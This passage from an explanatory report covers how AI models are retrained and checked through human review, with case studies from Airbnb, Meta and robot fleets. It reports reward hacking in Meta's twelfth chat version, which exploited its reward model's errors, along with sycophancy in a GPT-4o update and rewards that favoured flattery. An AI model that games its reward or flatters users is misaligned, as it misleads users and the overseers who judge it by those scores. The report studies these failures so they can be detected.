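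Across five collections of datasets, Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that scored better on the data used to choose them were no better, or were worse, on data held out from the start. The share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was more than two points.

Sunaryono's remedy is to divide the data into three parts, choose an update using two and test it on the third, then repeat this so that each part is used once for testing. The method accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements among accepted updates to 1.7% or less in every collection, but it also rejected some small, real improvements. It does not protect against systematic label errors, which would appear in all three parts.

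Small losses can also add up over many updates. If a test allows a loss of half a point, ten updates could each pass and together make the model five points worse. Comparing each new version with an older reference model, as well as with the previous version, would reveal the decline.

### Errors in standard test sets

Even the test sets that researchers use to compare models contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten of these sets and had people check them. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The estimate for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, was 6%, but experts who also checked unflagged pictures found many more errors, so the true figure is probably closer to 20%.

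Correcting the known label errors in the test barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking on the mislabelled pictures alone almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, came first on those pictures under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, so a test with the same mistakes counted their wrong answers as correct.

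A modest increase in such errors could therefore change which model a team should choose. In the ImageNet test set that Northcutt and colleagues used, 2.9% of pictures had a wrong label that people could correct. If that share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels. The exact share at which the ranking changes is uncertain, because a ResNet-50 model helped to find the mislabelled pictures, which may have favoured similar models.

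Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritizing high-quality labels for the test set, even if the budget then allows only lower-quality labels for training. A model can learn from training labels even when many are randomly wrong, but a team needs accurate test labels to check whether it has learned.

### Updates that add new errors

A retrained model's average accuracy can be measured correctly and still hide serious damage. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise letters and digits from about 5,000 clean images. They then retrained it on about 25,000 images with a 25% rate of label errors, which swapped "o" with "0" and "i" with "l".

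| Accuracy | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All characters | 64% | 77% |
| Digit 0 | 89% | 10% |
| Lower-case L | 77% | 17% |
| Upper-case Z | 79% | 21% |

The labels for "Z" had no added errors, so a team that checked only the characters it knew were affected would have missed that loss. The damage would matter to a company that uses the model to catch receipts from fake firms with names such as "Nlke", because the estimated chance of misreading that name rose from 55% to 86%.

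Srivastava and colleagues propose reporting two measures alongside accuracy. One is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which was 89% here. The other is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which was 71%. These figures imply that the update corrected about 20% of all test images and introduced errors in about 7%.

Some of a retrained model's new errors come from chance. When researchers trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, changing only random settings, the second version was wrong on 5.5% of the cases the first had got right, even though the two were equally accurate on average. Before blaming the new labels, a team can retrain on the old data to see how many changes to expect from chance alone.

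Checking accuracy for each type of answer may not be enough either. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues mislabeled some reviews of comedies before retraining a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At some error rates, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. At one of those rates, about 60% of the newly misclassified reviews were of comedies, compared with 20% when no label errors were added, so reading those reviews would have revealed the pattern.

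Adding accurate data to a model can make it worse for some cases. Siddappa and colleagues added laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, and compared it with a model retrained on the old types of data. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores. The model with laboratory results flagged more of the admitted patients overall, but it flagged only 4.2% of admitted patients who had no laboratory tests, compared with 18.8% for the other model. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

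The patients without tests had no new data, but they lost their places on the list to patients whose scores had risen. Using separate alert thresholds for the two groups reversed most or all of the loss with almost no drawback. A random test set can easily miss such problems, because a group that makes up 2% of requests would supply only about 134 of 6,700 cases. The team should therefore sample important small groups more heavily, then weight the results when calculating the overall error rate.

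*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of retraining models on data from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted in which weeks a patient would have repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar. Up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next.

Retraining on all past data gave an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 for retraining on only the latest batch or not at all. It also gave the most consistent predictions. Models retrained on only the latest batch often had larger differences in error rates between groups.

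Predictions changed more often for girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated families, and this was not always visible in overall accuracy. For example, 5.4% of children from lower-income families had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income families. These differences are small for a study of this size, and none of the models was very accurate. A changed prediction may also be a correction, so the number of changes shows how much needs checking, not how much harm an update did.

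An update can still cause trouble for the people who use the system. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same information for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. He cites research in which people working with an updated AI did worse until they had adjusted to it, an effect that testing the model alone would not detect.

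### Checks before and during release

An organisation can keep a set of old cases that every new version must get right, such as past incidents and errors it has fixed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, recommends adding new failures to this set as they occur. For NVIDIA's assistant, the set could include the vacation question. But a set of old cases cannot reveal new kinds of error, and the model may pass because the team trained it on those cases. Someone must also update the answers when a policy changes, or a model will pass by giving outdated ones.

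*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set. It also measures how often the new version chooses a different type of action, such as answering a request instead of passing it to a person. This measure can reveal an unintended change in policy, but not a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

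In a silent trial, the new model receives live requests but nobody sees or acts on its answers. The team can find crashes, delays and unexpected disagreements with the old model without exposing anyone to new errors. But the team cannot observe how people will respond to the answers, so it cannot detect error amplification. Silent trials are less suitable for chatbots, because the user's next message responds to what the old model said.

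An A/B test of the old and retrained models shows how people respond to each, and other changes during the trial affect both groups alike. But many A/B tests measure clicks, sales or satisfaction rather than correctness, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test even though it was sycophantic. The two groups also bring different requests, so detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 independently checked decisions per version.

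In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the rest get it only if it does well. This limits the harm from a bad update, but an early stage may be too small to reveal rare errors. If the first 3,000 decisions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Some harms, such as a borrower's default, also take months to appear, and by then every user may have the new version.

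A team can automate rollback by setting limits on errors or complaints in advance and restoring the previous model when a limit is exceeded. Rollback then happens only if those measures detect the problem, and it does not undo decisions already made. The team may also need to remove the failed version's decisions from the log before the next retraining.

These safeguards slow down good updates as well as bad ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* therefore suggests stricter tests for systems that can take high-impact actions and looser ones for those that can only read information.

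### What EU and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and medical devices. Three of its provisions bear directly on review and retraining:

- Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to recognise automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system.
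- Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any such feedback loops.
- Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor its performance throughout its life.

None of these provisions sets a sample size or requires reviewers to judge test cases without seeing the AI's answer.

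The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 still began to apply formally on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the regulation also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

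The postponed rules will generally apply to systems already in use before they take effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining alone counts as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Act has a separate category, "substantial modification", for changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). Retraining that the provider planned and assessed from the start can therefore fall outside this category.

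The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, explains how a company can seek approval for future changes when it applies to sell a device. In the plan, the company describes the intended changes, sets out how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

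Such plans are voluntary, and the guidance is not legally binding. A company that uses one must decide how it will judge an update before it sees the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a disappointing model. Bilionis and colleagues, citing a 2024 analysis, note that few approved AI devices report any retraining after release, so there is little public evidence about how well these plans work.

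## Review loops measured in working systems

Few organisations publish tests of review loops in live use. Pinterest tested retraining on recorded data and the CHARTwatch study simulated it, so neither could measure how a retrained model performed once people relied on it. Airbnb has released retrained models to its support agents, and Meta has released them to the public. Several robotics teams have retrained robots on their operators' corrections and then tested them on physical tasks.

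### Airbnb's support agents as reviewers

Airbnb's assistant searches a collection of policies, guides and past cases for documents relevant to a customer's question. It ranks them and passes the best ones to a language model, which drafts a reply. A support agent decides whether to use the draft.

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot in which 40 agents reviewed the assistant's work while they served customers in the United States. The agents worked in a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply, so they had time for extra questions. Each agent reviewed about 11 cases a day, and together they covered more than 5,000. For each case, the agent:

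1. compared two drafts and recorded which was better and by how much
2. recorded whether they would use the draft, and why
3. marked how relevant the documents behind the draft were
4. named any information that the assistant should have found but had not

A language model then compared these verdicts with what the agent had done, and people checked a sample. A verdict was suspect if the agent preferred one draft but sent the other, or called a policy irrelevant and then quoted it to the customer. Airbnb discarded low-scoring verdicts and slight preferences, and an AI judge removed more examples. The company then retrained the search, ranking and language models. The new process cut the time for an update from three months to weeks.

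Agents typically spent one to two minutes on each of the four review steps, but some cases took much longer, and the average times add up to about 16 minutes a case. At 11 cases, reviewing would take nearly three hours a day, although the longest times may include interruptions. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that these agents were about as productive as those who did no reviewing.

### How much did review on the job add?

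Airbnb already had a slower source of human labels. People judged logged and simulated cases in spreadsheets and labelling software, and others checked their work. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of the system on these offline labels and another on the agents' feedback, then compared both with the existing system on a later batch of the agents' cases.

In the table, recall is the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 75 search results, and precision is the share of the top eight that were relevant. The citation score measures how closely the sources cited in a draft matched those a person would cite.

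| Measure | Existing system | Offline labels | Agents' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation score | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Offline labels alone produced about half of the gain in recall and 70% of the gain in precision. If Airbnb had compared the new system only with the old one, it would have credited the whole gain to review on the job.

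The test also favoured the version trained on the agents' labels, because the agents labelled the test data too. The other version was trained on offline labels, none of which came from the agents.

In live use, people preferred the retrained system's drafts in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%. Agents' use of drafts rose by 4.5%. These are the study's most practical results, but both compare the new system only with the old one, so the gains include any improvement that offline labels would also have produced.

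The benefit also depended on the model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with other language models, the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.37 to 0.64, while that of a related 70-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

### Filtering the agents' feedback

The AI judge removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those meant for the language model. When Zhao and colleagues trained the system on the same feedback without this filter, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670, no better than with offline labels. The citation score fell from 0.131 to 0.112, while precision, helpfulness and correctness barely changed.

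This supports the claim that new data must be good, but the figures may not be fully reliable. Without the filter, recall, precision and the citation score match those of the version trained on offline labels to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The filtered system's precision was 0.402 in this experiment and 0.410 in the main one, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise.

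Stricter filtering helped the ranking model, which did best when trained only on verdicts that the checkers had confirmed. The search model did best when its training data also included verdicts that the checkers had disputed. Disputed verdicts may still contain enough correct information to help a search model, which needs examples from a wide range of topics.

Agents' preferences alone were a poor guide to accuracy. Training on clearly preferred drafts raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred drafts that agents had also chosen to use, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. An agent who must send a reply to a customer has a stronger reason to check its sources than one who is only asked which draft reads better.

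Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining on a mixture of old and new feedback gave 8% higher precision on older cases and 4% higher precision on recent ones than retraining on new feedback alone.

### Reviewing during or after the conversation

Live chat leaves less time for review, so Airbnb tested whether agents could give their verdicts after the conversation ended. In about 2,000 cases, delay made no clear difference to the first three steps, but the share of verdicts on missing information that passed the consistency check fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. Agents can reread two drafts at any time, but they may forget which documents they had to look up.

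These figures average human and AI scores, and the size of the drop depends on who did the checking. Consistency fell from 76.8% to 70.3% in the human checkers' scores and from 76.1% to 57.6% in the AI's. The drop in the human scores is about half the drop in the average.

Zhao and colleagues recommend asking about missing information during the conversation and leaving the other steps until later.

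### Consistency is not accuracy

The check on the agents' verdicts measures whether the verdicts match what the agents did, not whether they are correct. An agent who follows an outdated refund policy, marks it as relevant and quotes it to the customer will pass. The same limit applies to the finding that verdicts given on the job were more consistent than offline ones (92% against 44% for document relevance). An agent who has just written a reply can easily give verdicts that match it, but someone who labels the case later may be judging another person's reply.

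In the study, AI judges removed training examples that they rated poorly and helped score the helpfulness of the retrained system. A system trained on examples that an AI judge rated well may score well with a similar judge even if customers see no benefit. Each part of the helpfulness score agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time, so the judges could still share errors.

The pilot was also short and covered only English, so it could not show whether agents would become careless after months of extra questions.

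### Trained annotators at Meta

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024.

The reviewers were trained annotators. Some read a logged conversation and judged the last reply, while others chatted with a character and judged each reply as it came. The annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. Meta trained a reward model on their choices and used it to select training examples and to reward the chat model.

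Meta compared new versions with the current one in seven-day A/B tests. It measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight releases after launch improved engagement. If each release were equally likely to improve or reduce engagement, at least seven of eight would improve it only 3.5% of the time. The eleventh version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

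These tests measured whole releases, which included changes besides the annotators' latest verdicts. The ninth version could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%. The tenth could also add pictures without a request, and Nie and colleagues credit this as the main reason for a further gain of 2.1%. They caution that model updates do not explain all the growth in engagement over the period.

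Meta isolated the value of recent conversations in one A/B test of two versions trained from the same starting point. One was trained on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier models. The version trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

Annotators also had to supply new verdicts regularly. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 predicted 57% of the choices in October's logged conversations and 50% in October's live chats, the latter no better than guessing. After Meta added October's labels to the training data, accuracy on October's batch rose to 72% for logged conversations and 64% for live chats, and accuracy on September's batch changed little. The earlier model may have scored poorly on October's batch because the chat model's replies had changed, or because each batch reflected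 the habits of the people who labelled it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the training and test labels came from the same batches.

### Why the twelfth version failed

Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Yet on conversations from real users, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On Meta's internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. The chat model had apparently learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes on one type of conversation. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

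Meta now treats a very high score, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. It aims for a preference rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. The next three versions stayed below this limit and improved engagement again. Three versions are too few to establish the exact threshold, but the check takes little effort because a team can run it before release.

The company also tried to predict what users would do, such as continue the chat or click thumbs-up. It found several biases that made these predictions unsafe to use as a direct reward:

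- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often rewarded the answer that followed, so the model favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Many clicked as they said goodbye, which rewarded flattery and farewells, much as hearts did in Meta's other chatbot.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, drew a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, so a model could predict the reaction by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply.
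- A reaction could reflect satisfaction with an earlier part of the conversation.

Meta therefore uses predicted reactions only as extra scores when it selects training examples. The annotators' choices remain its main reward.

### One annotator or three?

Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, then trained one reward model on only the unanimous verdicts, another on all three verdicts even when they conflicted, and a third on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. The researchers tested each model against a single random verdict and against unanimous verdicts.

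| Training labels | Accuracy on single verdicts | Accuracy on unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous verdicts only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All verdicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training a reward model on one verdict per pair worked as well as training it on unanimous verdicts, with only a third as many verdicts. But testing it on single verdicts hid most of the improvement. Like other random label errors, disagreements between verdicts did more harm in testing than in training. A second type of reward model gave a similar result.

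An organisation with a limited budget could therefore collect one verdict on each training case and save repeated reviews for the test set. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not hold for factual tasks, because their annotators judged which reply was more engaging. Annotators who all agree may also share a bias, such as a liking for emojis.

### Engagement and correctness

Meta's results show that a review loop can improve what it measures, but Meta's loop measured engagement. A character can hold someone's attention by flattering them or making things up, and neither would count against it in these A/B tests.

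Other abilities declined. The seventh version solved 50.5% of the competition mathematics problems in one test, while the Llama model on which Meta built it solved 68.0%. On a test of short programming tasks, the seventh version scored 66.6% and the Llama model 86.0%. Meta accepted some loss because people use the characters mainly for conversation, but a bank or hospital could not assume that a model that engages users more also gives better answers.

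The annotators did improve how accurately characters followed their creators' instructions. Before launch, Meta also asked some of them to test for this and rewrite replies that broke the instructions. The share of such replies, as scored by an AI judge, fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, though other parts of the training also changed over that period.

### Human and automated feedback on websites

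Neither Airbnb nor Meta tested whether automated feedback could replace its human reviewers. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared automated with human feedback on AI-generated websites, though in a study rather than a deployed product.

Two AI models, Qwen and Inkling, each built 100 websites. Twenty-four people tried to complete tasks on them, such as finding and filtering products, and wrote comments on any problems. The researchers also recorded the participants' screens and had an AI identify problems in the recordings. Feedback also came from an AI agent that attempted the tasks and another that only read the websites' code.

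A coding agent then repaired the websites in response to each type of feedback. Li and colleagues used the repairs to rewrite the original building steps, so that each training example showed how the model could have built the better website from the start. They trained a separate version of each model on each type of feedback and had each version build 14 new websites. The table shows how many of 184 tasks an AI agent could complete on these websites.

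| Feedback used in training | Inkling | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| People's written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| AI analysis of recordings of people | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| AI agent's attempts at the tasks | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| AI reading of the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Feedback from the AI agent worked better than people's written comments for both models. But recordings of people worked best, which suggests that users' actions revealed more than their comments. For example, someone may click the same button twice in confusion and later forget to mention it.

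The measure may have favoured automated feedback, because an AI agent also judged whether the finished websites worked. As a check, six people compared pairs of websites, and training on the recordings again came first for both models, but by a small margin. Inkling was rated 1,023 with the training and 997 without it, so people would be expected to prefer the trained version about 54% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

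The AI that read the code also reported more problems, about 15 per website, while the other sources reported between two and four. Its feedback was the best for repairing the original websites, raising task completion from 81% to 86% for Inkling and from 94% to 97% for Qwen, but the worst for training. Feedback that leads to a good correction in one case can therefore be poor training for later cases.

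### Robots that learn from corrections

A robot's operator can take control and demonstrate the right movement instead of only reporting a failure. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Sirius, in which an operator watched a robot arm work and took over when it made a mistake or seemed about to. The robot then learned from its own actions and the operator's corrections, and the cycle repeated for three rounds.

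Sirius does not treat all recorded actions equally. It gives extra weight to corrections and ignores the robot's last 15 actions before each one, about two seconds' worth, because the operator takes time to react to a mistake. Training maximises the average of:

w(c) × log π(a | s), where w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes the recorded action a in situation s, and c is the type of action, such as a correction. P(c) is that type's share of the recorded data, and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Sirius sets P*(c) to 50% for corrections. If corrections made up 10% of the data, each would count five times as much as it would with equal weights.

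The system outperformed earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Ordinary imitation of the same data did much worse, because the robot also copied the mistakes that had led to the corrections. In simulation, performance fell when Liu and colleagues removed either the extra weight on corrections or the penalty on the actions before them.

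The choice of cases also mattered. In one simulated task, the team kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded attempts, discarding those with the fewest corrections first. The robot did at least as well with these 500 as with the full set. Four other ways of choosing 500 attempts, including random selection, gave worse results.

The evidence from real robots is limited. Each task had a single operator, and the team trained each method once and tested it in 32 trials. A robot that succeeded in 26 of 32 trials could have a true success rate between about 65% and 91%. The study also didn't compare corrections with an equal number of new demonstrations.

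A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), detects failures automatically and requests human help. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. However, ARMADA started with a higher intervention rate, so it had more room to improve.

### Separating corrections from practice

The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had learned from demonstrations, then let it practise. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and an operator corrected some attempts as they happened.

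A second model learned from these verdicts to predict how many steps remained until success. Actions that improved the prediction by enough were labeled positive, and the rest negative. The robot's model trained on all the actions with their labels, and in use it was instructed to act in the positive way. This lets a robot learn from a failed attempt without simply copying it.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but doubled after the second, so a team that stopped after one round would have concluded that retraining had failed.

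The box experiment does not show how much the corrections contributed, because no robot learned from the same attempts without them. In two other experiments, people made no corrections and only judged whole attempts. In one, a robot folding T-shirts and shorts completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds. In the other, a robot that often folded a shirt with the collar facing down learned to fold it properly 97% of the time.

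Amin and colleagues argue that corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot actions it would not try on its own. They doubt that corrections can fix everything, since taking over disrupts the task and operators cannot correct subtle faults consistently. Results also depended on the training method as well as the quality of the labels, since two other methods did far worse with the same data.

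Their method assumes that operators always act well, so it marks every correction as positive. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same for humanoid robots in shops. This simplifies training, but an operator who repeatedly uses a poor grip will teach it to the robot as a good example.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to 16 two-armed robots that shared one model across eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and making tea. The robots learned from their own attempts and from occasional human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95%. This result also combines the effects of practice and intervention.

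### When operators only report success or failure

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The robots first learned from demonstrations and corrections. After that, operators only reset the equipment and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, so any further improvement came without new corrections.

The robots learned by imitating their own successful attempts, never the failed ones. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared model more often on the closest matches, usually ten.

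With a fleet of 96 robots, the success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, where failures fell from 25 to 2. Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, and larger fleets generally did better because they collected more attempts.

The experiment shows that simple verdicts can support large gains once a system succeeds most of the time. It doesn't show that corrections are unnecessary, because the robots had already learned from them. Success was also relatively easy to judge, since an operator can see whether a phone is in its box, whereas a support agent who approves a reply may never find out whether the advice was right.

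### What each study compared

| Study | Who reviewed, and when | Compared with | Main result | Not isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb support, Zhao and colleagues | Support agents, during or soon after each case | Existing system and offline human labels | Recall 0.708, against 0.634 and 0.670 | Better labels from a test set that suited them |
| Meta characters, Nie and colleagues | Trained annotators, from logs and in live test chats | Previous version, in A/B tests | Seven of eight releases raised engagement | Review from new features and training methods |
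| Generated websites, Li and colleagues | Study participants and AI, after the websites were built | Untrained models and other feedback | Recordings of people did best, and an AI agent's feedback beat written comments | Source of feedback from its quantity |
| Sirius robots, Liu and colleagues | Operators, during the task | Other training methods | 27% better on real robots | Corrections from an equal number of new demonstrations |
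| Laundry, espresso and boxes, Amin and colleagues | Operators during some attempts, raters for success or failure | Model trained on demonstrations | Output more than doubled on the hardest tasks | Corrections from practice, where robots had both |
| Fleet of 16 robots, Wang and colleagues | Operators, during some attempts | Model before practice and other methods | 95% average success | Interventions from practice |
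| Fleet of 96 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Operators, after each attempt | Model before practice | Phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3% | Later practice from the earlier corrections it built on |
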